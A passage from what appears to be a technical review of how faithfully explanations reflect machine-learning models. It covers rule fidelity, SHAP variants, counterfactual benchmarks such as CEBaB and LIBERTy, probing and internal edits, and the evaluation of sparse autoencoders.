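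The bird labels probably encourage this behaviour. If Raman and colleagues used Koh and colleagues' species-wide labels along with their 112 attributes, a model could identify the species from the bird's head, infer its tail colour, and be marked correct even when the tail was out of view. The larger gap on everyday scenes, where the labels describe the individual image, fits this explanation.

Raman and colleagues also prove that such shortcuts can be accurate. Suppose a model knows s other attributes, each of which appears in at least a share β of images and, when it appears, predicts the tail colour with an error of at most α. An estimator that never uses the tail can then have an error of at most

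α + (1 − β)ˢ.

The second term is the chance that none of the s clues appears, if they occur independently. With five clues that each appear in half of the images and are wrong 5% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.5⁵, or about 8%. A model can therefore predict the attribute with about 92% accuracy from the clues alone.

Training images with more varied combinations of attributes make these clues less reliable. When the researchers increased the variety, estimates differed less among images with the same attribute label, for drawings, birds and everyday scenes. They also recommend newer bottleneck designs, such as concept embedding models and a version that represents uncertainty about each attribute, but the evidence for these is mixed. On everyday scenes, the version with uncertainty responded three times as strongly to covering the right region as to covering another (0.024 against 0.008),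 but on birds neither design showed a difference of more than 0.001.

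## Testing whether the model relies on the named attributes

A rule can reproduce every output of a model and still name the wrong attribute, as in the earlier example of beds and pillows. Suppose a classifier outputs "bedroom" whenever it detects a curtain and ignores everything else, while the rule meant to explain it predicts "bedroom" whenever there is a bed. Suppose also that beds and curtains always occur together in a probe dataset of 1,000 photographs.

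| Photograph contains | Number in the probe dataset | Classifier's output | Rule's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed and curtain | 400 | bedroom | bedroom |
| Neither | 600 | other | other |
| Bed only | 0 | other | bedroom |
| Curtain only | 0 | bedroom | other |

The rule has a fidelity of 100% because no photograph in the dataset contains a bed without curtains or curtains without a bed. If a share q of photographs contains only one of the two, fidelity is 1 − q. In a new collection where q is 2%, the rule still has a fidelity of 98%, although it is wrong about every photograph that could show which object the model relies on.

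Fitting a rule with both attributes doesn't solve the problem. When the two labels are equal, the score w₁·bed + w₂·curtain depends only on w₁ + w₂. The L1 penalty is also the same for any split of a total weight of 4 into two non-negative parts, so the choice of split is arbitrary. A squared penalty is lower for 2 and 2 than for 4 and 0, since 2² + 2² is less than 4² + 0², so it would give half the weight to an object that the classifier ignores.

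Whether the error matters depends on where people use the classifier. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal classifier whose explanations ignore marsupials, an omission that may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia. Researchers may therefore have to measure faithfulness again for each new setting.

### Explanations that hid race and gender

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built explanations that copied a classifier but deliberately left out the inputs people would object to. The classifier predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They showed 47 law students the 37 facts recorded about each defendant and asked which a model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

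The researchers then trained a classifier on records of about 32,000 defendants from US state courts. It used race and gender but neither of the wanted facts, and was right in 83.28% of held-out cases. It consisted of nested if-then rules, so they could show it to participants. They also produced three explanations of it by fitting sets of if-then rules to its outputs, using a method that can forbid some inputs and favour others. Then 41 of the students each saw either the classifier or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

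| What participants saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four inputs | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with the wanted facts but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Readers cannot tell from the fidelity scores that two of the explanations omit race and gender, because the scores are too similar. Each group had only about ten people, and the percentages are consistent with one person out of 11 for the classifier and eight out of nine for the most trusted explanation. A difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand studies, but chance could easily explain the difference between 70% and 88%. The instructions to participants included a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

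Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that such explanations exist under fairly general conditions. Let e be the share of cases on which the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model. Let r be the disagreement between the model and the best substitute that does not use the forbidden inputs. Finally, let a be the extra error from explaining that substitute without the forbidden inputs. Some explanation without those inputs then disagrees with the original model on at most

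e + 2r + a

of cases. If e and r are 1% and a is 0.5%, its fidelity is at least 96.5%.

The researchers say r is small because other facts about a defendant reveal race and gender. But r would also be small if race and gender seldom changed the classifier's output, and then omitting them would conceal less. Changing only the race in each record and counting how many outputs change would help distinguish these explanations.

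DFKI, a German centre for AI research, recommends checking a surrogate's "internal fidelity" as well as its outputs. One way is to use a method such as SHAP to find which inputs most influence the surrogate's output and which most influence the model's, and then compare them. The result depends on how SHAP divides credit between correlated inputs, and researchers disagree about how it should do this.

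### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP is based on Shapley values, a way of dividing a group's earnings among its members. It reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much the model's expected output changes at each step, and averages over all possible orders. The contribution of input i is

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of inputs revealed before i and v(S) is the expected output when only those inputs are known. To calculate v(S), SHAP has to fill in the unknown inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways of doing this. The observational version fills them in with values that usually accompany the known ones. The interventional version breaks the link and draws them independently of the known ones.

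In the bedroom example, the classifier outputs 1 if there is a curtain and 0 otherwise. The expected output is 0.4 before either object is revealed and 1 for a photograph with both, so there is 0.6 to divide between them. In the interventional version, revealing the bed doesn't change the expected output, so the curtain gets 0.6 and the bed gets zero. In the observational version, a bed implies a curtain, so whichever object is revealed first gets the whole 0.6. Averaging over the two orders gives each object 0.3.

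The argument for the interventional version is that an input the model doesn't use should get no credit. Chen and colleagues give the example of people refused a loan who want to know what the lender's model responds to. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by their contributions, and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more. This follows from the definition, since the interventional contribution in a linear model is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the amount by which the score changes when input i moves to its mean μᵢ. The experiment doesn't show whether an applicant could change one input without affecting others.

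The case for the observational version is strongest when the model is only a means of studying the world. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of those genes. They fitted a model with an L1 penalty, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one because it also assigned credit to the dropped genes. However, an elastic net, which combines the L1 and squared penalties, spread the weight across correlated genes during training, and its interventional ranking did about as well. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours.

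Observational contributions can also point to hidden proxies. In a model that predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, body mass index received credit although the model never used it. Such credit could alert an auditor to a sensitive attribute that the model infers from other inputs. An auditor who took this credit as proof that the model receives the attribute as an input would repeat the mistake Rudin found in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

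Critics of the interventional version object that it evaluates the model on combinations that never occur, where the model's behaviour may be irrelevant. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still described the choice between versions as controversial. The interventional version is better for finding out what a model relies on, because unusual combinations separate the effect of beds from that of curtains. Chen and colleagues also prefer it for most explanations of models. However, it requires inputs that a researcher can change separately, and a photograph has no "bed" column to set to zero.

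### Finding inputs where the attributes differ

The easiest test for photographs uses existing labels. A researcher selects the images with a bed but no curtain, and those with a curtain but no bed, and measures fidelity on each group separately. The curtain classifier would disagree with the bed rule on every image in both groups.

Such images may be scarce. If one in a thousand of ADE20k's 19,733 images had one object without the other, there would be only about 20 to test. They may also be unusual in other ways. Many beds without curtains are in hospital wards, so a classifier that does use beds might still output "ward" because of the medical equipment. Low fidelity on these images shows that the rule is wrong about them, but does not identify the attribute the classifier uses. Even if fidelity is high, the classifier may be using a third object, such as a pillow, that accompanies every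 bed.

### Editing restaurant reviews

A stronger test changes one attribute in an input and leaves the rest alone. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to reviews from the booking site OpenTable. The models being explained predicted a review's star rating. The attributes were food, service, ambiance and noise, each positive, negative or unknown.

The researchers started with 2,299 reviews and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them with one attribute changed. For example, a worker might turn "excellent lobster" into "terrible lobster" but keep the praise for the decor and the complaint about the waiter. With the originals, this made 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the attributes in each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the attribute had the intended new value.

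For a review x and its edited version x′, the effect of the edit on model f is

effect = f(x′) − f(x),

where f gives a probability for each star rating. An explanation method has to estimate this effect without using the edited text. Its error is the average distance between its estimates and the measured effects.

Abraham and colleagues use three distances to compare the predicted changes with the actual ones. Suppose there are only three ratings, and an edit changes their probabilities by 0.5, 0.1 and −0.6, while the explanation predicts changes of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4. The Euclidean distance (L2) is 0.28. The cosine distance, which compares only the direction of the changes, is 0.004. The difference in length, which ignores direction, is 0.28. The explanation correctly predicts which ratings become more likely but underestimates the two largest changes.

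The edits also show how the model's behaviour differs from people's. The table gives the average change in BERT's predicted star rating when an attribute goes from negative to positive. BERT is a language model the researchers fine-tuned on the reviews.

| Attribute | Change in human rating | Change in BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
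| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, and the attributes rank in the same order in both. But BERT responds about 45% more strongly to service than human raters do. An explanation that gave the human figures would describe the reviews correctly but understate the effect of service on the model's output.

### How explanation methods compared with simple baselines

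The baseline in CEBaB needs no theory of how the model works. To estimate how the model's output for a review x would change if the food were bad, it finds another original review with the attribute values that the edited version of x should have, and subtracts the model's output for x from the model's output for that review. A separate classifier provides the attribute values.

S-Learner is the method closest to the label rules discussed so far. It fits a logistic regression from attribute labels to the model's output, then changes one attribute value and records how the regression's prediction changes. CONEXP subtracts the average output for texts with one attribute value from the average for texts with another. INLP and CausaLM estimate what the model would output if its internal representation lacked the attribute. The table gives errors for BERT with five star ratings, where lower is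 better.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random estimates | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matching baseline | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that most methods cannot beat the baseline. S-Learner does beat it on L2, as it also does for the three other models they tested with five ratings. Regression on attributes is therefore among the better methods here. The test favoured it, since four attributes account for much of the content of a short restaurant review.

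The comparison disadvantages methods that receive less information. The baseline and S-Learner have information about whether an edit makes the food better or worse, but TCAV, ConceptSHAP, CausaLM and INLP do not. The researchers also trained TCAV's "food" direction to separate reviews that expressed an opinion of the food from reviews that didn't, not to separate praise from complaint. TCAV's cosine error of 1.00, the same as for random estimates, is therefore unsurprising and is weak evidence of how TCAV performs with a suitable direction.

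An edit can change more than the attribute it was meant to change. For example, one edit of a review was meant to make the ambiance negative and reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Another edit of the same review was meant to remove any judgement of the ambiance and reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Raters gave the first text one star and the second five, but the two also differ in the writer's overall opinion, which no attribute label records. To measure this kind of noise, Abraham and colleagues compared 176 pairs of edits that had the same original and the same goal, and found that the ratings in most pairs differed by at most one star. Differences of this size are less worrying for averages over many reviews, but one star is as large as the average effect of service on the human ratings.

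### Edits written by language models

Human edits are expensive, so later researchers had language models write them. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) prompts a language model to change one attribute of a text while keeping the others fixed, then uses the explained model's response to the edited text as the explanation. On CEBaB, this worked better than matching a review with a similar one.

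Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, obtained the opposite result. They replaced human edits with texts from a process whose causes they had defined. Their three datasets cover job applications, descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about the risk of workplace violence. Each dataset has a graph of at least eight attributes, with equations for how some affect others. GPT-4o writes a text from the attribute values, an outline and some facts about the author. To make an edited version, the researchers change one attribute, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same outline and author.

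They tested explanations of three smaller models that they trained on the task, and of Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, which they did not train further. The error below is the mean of the three CEBaB distances. The order score measures how often an explanation correctly ranks the effects of two changes, and guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
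| CEBaB's matching baseline | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Erasing the attribute inside the model (symptoms only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method looks for texts that a network trained on the same task represents similarly. Its advantage depended on the model being explained. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa, a text classifier the researchers had trained on the same labels, but 0.48 for GPT-4o, slightly below the 0.52 of another matching method.

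Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they imitate the way people edit short texts. The two benchmarks also measure different effects. In the job applications, gender affects a candidate's quality only through other attributes such as education and experience, so changing gender changes those too. A model that ignored gender would still give a different output if the candidate's education had changed. This total effect is useful for studying how outcomes differ between groups, but it cannot show that the model relies on gender itself. A language model that writes an edit also has to guess how much the education should change, without seeing the equations.

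The researchers also measured how strongly each model responded to edits. They report that GPT-4o and Llama responded less than the trained models, especially to race, gender and age, and suggest safety training as the reason. The pattern is less consistent than they report. In the nurse interviews, GPT-4o responded most strongly to race of the five models, at 0.724, compared with an effect of 0.484 in the process that generated the data. It also had the lowest response of the five to general weakness, a medical symptom. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

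*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) has a language model label each rewritten text again, to confirm that the target attribute changed and the others did not. In its example, a rewritten sentence about a papaya must describe a new texture but keep the colour. This check would catch an unintended change to a listed attribute, but would miss a change in tone if tone was not listed. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses edits to test a language model's own stated reasons, comparing the measured effect of an attribute on the model's answers with the effect that its explanations imply.

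For images, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) asks a vision-language model to explain its answer, edits the object the explanation mentions, and asks the question again. A language model then judges whether the answer and explanation changed consistently. Four models scored between 0.44 and 0.51 when the judge graded yes or no, and between 0.52 and 0.57 when it could give partial credit. The scores therefore depend partly on the grading method, and a poor image edit could also lower them.

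*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) uses the language of cause and effect but does not test the original model on edited inputs. It trains a surrogate that contains a causal graph of attributes, then estimates an attribute's effect by changing its value in the surrogate and recalculating the surrogate's output. If the surrogate had learned "bed" where the model uses curtains, the estimated effects would repeat that error. One version of the surrogate also receives the model's true score as an input, which makes high fidelity easier to reach and less informative.

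### Decoding an attribute from the features

Another approach is to look for the attribute inside the model with a probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute label from the model's features. If a probe can detect beds, the features contain information about beds. Later layers may still not use that information, since a network can keep information that its task doesn't require.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tests this by training language models on data in which a property such as a verb's tense could not help with the task, and comparing them with models for which the property was useful. Probes detected the property about equally well in both. This was true even when the models learned their word representations from scratch, so they could not have inherited the information from earlier training on other text.

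Probe accuracy also does not measure how much an attribute contributes. In a speech model examined in *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. This difference does not show that the speaker's identity influences the representation more, because each score depends on how hard the prediction is. If the attributes are correlated, a probe for one may also detect the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even if the features contain no information about the attribute.

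A low score can be misleading too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. The researchers used patching, which replaces parts of a model's internal state with the corresponding parts computed from another image. In the middle layers, patching the parts that represented the objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from those parts, but patching them did not affect the answer.

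### Editing the model's internal state

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) uses probes to remove a property, such as each word's part of speech, from BERT's internal representation, then passes the altered representation to the layer that predicts words. If the predictions hardly change, the model made little use of the property. The results showed that the model does not necessarily use the properties that probes detect well.

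Removing a bed from a picture may also remove its pillows and shadow, whereas editing the model's internal values could in principle change only its estimate of "bed". This is easy in a concept bottleneck model, because each attribute has its own number. In an ordinary network, researchers first have to find how the attribute is represented, usually with a probe.

The simplest edit subtracts the part of the features that lies along the probe's direction. If h is the feature vector and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the edited features are

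h′ = h − (w·h)w.

Suppose the first feature represents beds and the second represents curtains, with h = (2, 3). A perfect bed probe would have w = (1, 0), and the edit would give (0, 3). But if beds and curtains usually occurred together in the probe's training data, the probe might learn w = (0.8, 0.6), and the edit would give (−0.72, 0.96). Because the curtain feature has fallen from 3 to 0.96, the output of a classifier that uses only curtains would change, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses beds.

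*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that it is hard to train a probe to use only the intended attribute. Even under conditions that strongly favoured this, the probe gave some weight to other features.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore scores internal edits on two properties. Completeness measures how fully the edit changes the target attribute, and selectivity measures how little it changes other attributes. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.45. Making no edit gives perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero. Like the checks on rewritten texts, selectivity covers only attributes that somebody has labelled.

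In the CEBaB results, INLP, which repeats the subtraction above with a new probe each time, had one of the lowest cosine errors for BERT, at 0.59. For GPT-2, an early text-generating model, its error was 1.00, no better than random. So the same kind of internal edit can predict how rewriting a text affects one model but fail to do so for another.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows that a probe's direction can differ widely from what the model uses. The researchers took a probe that detects whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, represents a statement as true. They split the probe's direction into features from a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their features. Switching off the shared features changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared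 with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The researchers counted these changes only if the model still produced coherent text, since an edit that damages the whole model would also change its answers. Switching off the shared features still left at least 73% of the answers unchanged, which could mean that the model mostly relies on other features, or that other features compensate when the shared ones are missing.

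## Judging sparse autoencoders by labelled attributes

The features in the Gemma experiment came from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a language model's activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each entry a feature. Training uses no attribute labels, so researchers name the features afterwards, often by having another language model describe the texts that activate them. They do need labelled attributes to judge the dictionary, because nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses.

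Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the basic design. An encoder turns the activation vector x into feature values h, and a decoder turns these into an approximation x̂:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E),
x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of W_D are the dictionary. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ |hₖ|.

This is the same L1 penalty, applied to the feature values for each input instead of to the weights of a rule. The dictionaries in SAEBench have between 4,000 and 65,000 features, and researchers usually aim to have 20 to 200 of them active at a time.

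The sparsity penalty can make features differ from the attributes people would name. Suppose the activation is m for most mammals and m + p for pigs, where m and p are perpendicular and have length 1. A dictionary containing m and p rebuilds both activations exactly, and a pig activates two features, for a total penalty of 2. A dictionary containing m and (m + p)/√2 also rebuilds both exactly, but a pig activates only the second feature, for a penalty of √2 (about 1.41). Training therefore favours the second dictionary, whose "mammal" feature does not activate for pigs. Karvonen and colleagues call this absorption.

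### Reconstruction, prediction and intervention

Researchers score these dictionaries in three ways. A reconstruction score measures how well the model works when x̂ replaces x. If H is the model's loss in predicting the next word, the usual version is

loss recovered = (H_reconstructed − H_zero) / (H_original − H_zero),

where H_zero is the loss after setting the activations to zero. With losses of 3 for the original model, 10 with zeros and 3.7 with the reconstruction, the score is 0.9. Setting activations to zero damages a model badly, so this baseline is easy to beat. If replacing the activations with their average gave a loss of 5, the same reconstruction would score only 0.65 against that baseline.

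In sparse probing, a researcher chooses a labelled attribute, such as "written in French", and selects the k features whose average values differ most between texts with and without it. The researcher then fits a logistic regression that predicts the attribute from those features, and uses its accuracy as the prediction score.

An intervention score measures what happens when a researcher changes feature values and returns the altered activations to the model. In RAVEL, one of the tests in SAEBench, a good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. A prediction score, like the accuracy of any probe, cannot replace such a test.

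### A dictionary built from known attributes

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a dictionary from labels to measure what a good dictionary could achieve. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". GPT-2 Small does this well, and earlier research had identified 26 attention heads (components that move information between words) that it uses for the task.

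They described each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name (John), the other name (Mary), and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, the dictionary has one vector, such as

v(other = Mary) = average of x over sentences where the other name is Mary − average of x over all sentences.

The reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus three vectors, one per attribute. To change Mary to Anna, a researcher subtracts v(other = Mary) and adds v(other = Anna). Simple averages are enough because the attributes vary independently in these sentences. Makelov and colleagues recommend a least-squares fit when attributes are correlated.

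They calculated the vectors from 20,000 sentences and compared the dictionary with two kinds of autoencoder, one trained on sentences of this type and the other on ordinary web text. To score an edit, they counted how often the model predicted the same next word as it did when they inserted activations from a real sentence about Anna. Edits with the labelled dictionary, which replace one vector with another, led to the same prediction in more than 80% of cases throughout.

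The autoencoders did worse, although the researchers could change whichever features worked best for each sentence, regardless of the features' labels. With up to six changes, autoencoders trained on the task could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that is not repeated. The results for the repeated name were mostly uninformative, because the model often gave the right answer without any edit. Autoencoders trained on web text often needed 32 or more changes, and some of these edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. They did no better than task-trained autoencoders whose dictionary vectors were random.

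This last result counts against the autoencoders trained on web text, but it comes from one small model, and Makelov and colleagues did not tune the training exhaustively. The labelled dictionary also had the advantage of being built for the tested attributes.

Many autoencoder features matched an attribute. The researchers measured the match with the F1 score, treating each feature as a detector that is either active or inactive. When they kept only the task autoencoders' features with scores of at least 0.6, the model retained much of its performance. Editing with the best-matching features was also not much worse than editing with freely chosen ones. So for these autoencoders, the attribute labels were a reasonable guide to what the features did.

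In one attention head, removing the information about either name changed the model's preference for the right answer by about the same amount. Yet the autoencoders found a matching feature for nearly all of the 216 possible names in the unrepeated role, but never for more than 22 in the repeated role, even with 8,192 features. The vectors for the repeated names were slightly shorter, and squared error gives less weight to short vectors whatever their effect on the output. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the vectors for the unrepeated names, the autoencoder found features for more of the repeated ones.

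### Do the features help to predict labelled attributes?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested prediction on 113 yes/no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, took the activations at the last word, and fitted a logistic regression to 16 or 128 autoencoder features. They compared this with methods that used the activations directly, including ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

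For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, because choosing by test results would have favoured whichever side had more variants. They then checked whether adding autoencoder classifiers to the available methods improved the result. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an autoencoder classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding the classifiers also gave no meaningful gain with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, the autoencoder classifier had no advantage on mislabelled data and was often worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

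These results are better evidence of whether the features are useful than of whether they are correct. An autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so they contain no information that the other classifiers lack. The features can help only by making the relevant information easier to find when data are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage.

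Individual features provide more direct evidence. One feature was narrower than its description, "mentions of living rooms", suggests. It had an AUC of 0.99 for finding the phrase in English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Another feature had the wrong description, "names of researchers and scientific authors", although it had an AUC of 0.989 for places in Italy.

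Kantamneni and colleagues discuss a 2024 study by Bricken and colleagues in which autoencoder features slightly outperformed ordinary activations on one dataset. That study used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which autoencoder classifiers beat the last-word baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the baseline a way to combine information from all the words. They describe a sample of 60 datasets, but these rates fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the changes depend on a handful of datasets.

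Wrong labels can make comparisons between sparse autoencoder features and other classifiers misleading. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature often disagreed with the labels, and a vote among three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. On those sentences, the feature was more accurate than logistic regression. But the two were about equally accurate overall, so the feature must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled sentences. Any classifier that follows the labels less closely has an advantage where the labels are wrong. The researchers also found the same labelling errors using logistic regression.

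### How far the scores agree

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types and compared them on eight measures. The type with the best reconstruction was often not the best on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also rebuild the activations from the first part of the dictionary alone, reconstructed less well than two simpler types but led on five of the eight measures at typical numbers of active features. The original ReLU design had the worst reconstruction but, with more than 200 active features, the best score for predicting attributes from a single feature. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction but made absorption worse for every type.

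Two of the intervention measures in SAEBench test how an edit affects a classifier that the researchers trained, rather than how it affects the language model's behaviour. For spurious correlation removal, the researchers train a classifier on texts where every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. They remove the features most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on balanced texts. If accuracy rises from 60% to 74%, and a classifier trained on professions without the bias reaches 95%, the score is 14/35, or 0.4. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features for one class and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse. The language model itself might not respond to these edits.

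In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked how stable the scores are by running each measure five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. He then calculated how large a difference between two single runs must be to exceed the noise.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
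| Prediction from one feature, SAEBench's 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, intended change only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For targeted probe perturbation, one autoencoder would need to score almost twice as high as another before a single run could separate them. The overall RAVEL score varies much less from run to run than its score for intended changes. Since the overall score is the average of the scores for intended changes and avoided side effects, those two scores must move in opposite directions between runs.

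Chanin also tracked the scores during training. With 500 features removed, scores on both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, which would make an untrained autoencoder look better than a trained one. Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their patterns no longer hold at 500 features, but spurious correlation removal scores also fell for two of four autoencoders when only 10 features were removed. Chanin recommends dropping both measures.

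Agreement between measures depended on how different the autoencoders were. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 across four very different autoencoders, but only 0.08 across four Matryoshka variants, which the measures ranked almost independently. These correlations are very imprecise because each compares rankings of only four items. However, only 7 of 34 scores could distinguish the variants from one another better than chance, and four of those were reconstruction scores. So a developer who makes a small change and runs SAEBench once learns little from most of the measures.

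### Planted features

Researchers who generate artificial data can choose the true features themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) represents each of 16,384 true features as a vector and generates activations by summing the vectors of the active features, about 34 at a time. The activations have only 768 dimensions, so the vectors overlap. Some features are correlated, and others form hierarchies in which one feature can be active only if another is, as "dog" would require "animal". The autoencoders have 4,096 features, and the benchmark measures how closely these match true features.

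No type of autoencoder recovered the planted features perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders matched them best despite poor reconstruction, as SAEBench had suggested for real models. Another type, which selects features one at a time, reconstructed well by using the overlap between vectors, without learning the planted features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a larger gap. The data had 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions, and the autoencoders had the correct dictionary size and number of active features. Three types of autoencoder explained between 67% and 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the planted features. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data, so the task was possible.

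Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an autoencoder that fails on their artificial data is unlikely to work on a real language model, because the data satisfy the method's assumption that activations are sums of feature vectors. This is plausible but depends on how much the features in the data overlap. The researchers estimate that the overlap corresponds to about a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If real models have far fewer features, the real task may be easier in that respect.

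### A finding about the model or a failure of the method

When a dictionary does not match human attributes, the model may organise its information differently. Makelov and colleagues consider a dictionary in which each feature stands for a pair of names and each name belongs to two pairs. A feature for "Mary or Anna" is active whenever the name is Mary, so its recall for "Mary" is 1. If the two names are equally common, only half of its activations are for Mary, so its precision is 0.5. Its F1 score is then 2 × 0.5 × 1/(0.5 + 1), or 0.67, below the 0.8 that the researchers mostly required. The dictionary could still support precise edits, since changing a name would mean removing at most two features and adding at most two. Makelov and colleagues think their autoencoders learned something like this, with features for small, overlapping groups of names. Their editing test therefore does not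 depend on what the features are called.

However, a dictionary with overlapping groups does not show that the model itself uses such groups. In the pig example, two dictionaries describe the same activations perfectly, and the penalty determines which one the autoencoder learns. The order of the names raises a similar doubt. It has only two values, but the autoencoders split it into ten or more features with no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues say this need not be a failure, because the two values may not be part of the sparsest description of the activations. They also simulated data with two clusters and found that many random features could achieve a lower training loss than one feature per cluster, even with unlimited data, so the splitting can come from the training objective alone.

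When an autoencoder misses an attribute, a dictionary built from labels can help to show whether the cause is the method or the way the model represents information. Makelov and colleagues tried describing each sentence by its first, second and third names, and the resulting dictionary approximated the model poorly. No autoencoder was involved, so that failure is evidence about GPT-2. Its activations evidently express which name is repeated, which a sum of one vector per position cannot do. With the attributes that worked, replacing a single vector was enough to control the output. An autoencoder that misses most of the repeated names in the same activations therefore probably does so because of the method.

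A check that takes less work is to predict the attribute from all the activations, which gives a limit similar to the fidelity ceiling in ELUDE. If that also fails, the model may not represent the attribute, at least in a form the classifier can use. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gemma-2-2B, represents attributes such as professions only weakly. If the full activations predict the attribute well and a few features do not, the autoencoder has either lost the information or spread it over many features.

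Supporters also reply that labels test only a small part of what autoencoders are for. Karvonen and colleagues point out that their labelled attributes cover a tiny fraction of the features in a large dictionary, and the main attraction of the method is that it might find attributes nobody thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues list some successes of this kind, such as finding and removing a bias in a classifier and identifying unwanted features in a model of human preferences. They add that each study examined a single case and that the baselines varied in strength.
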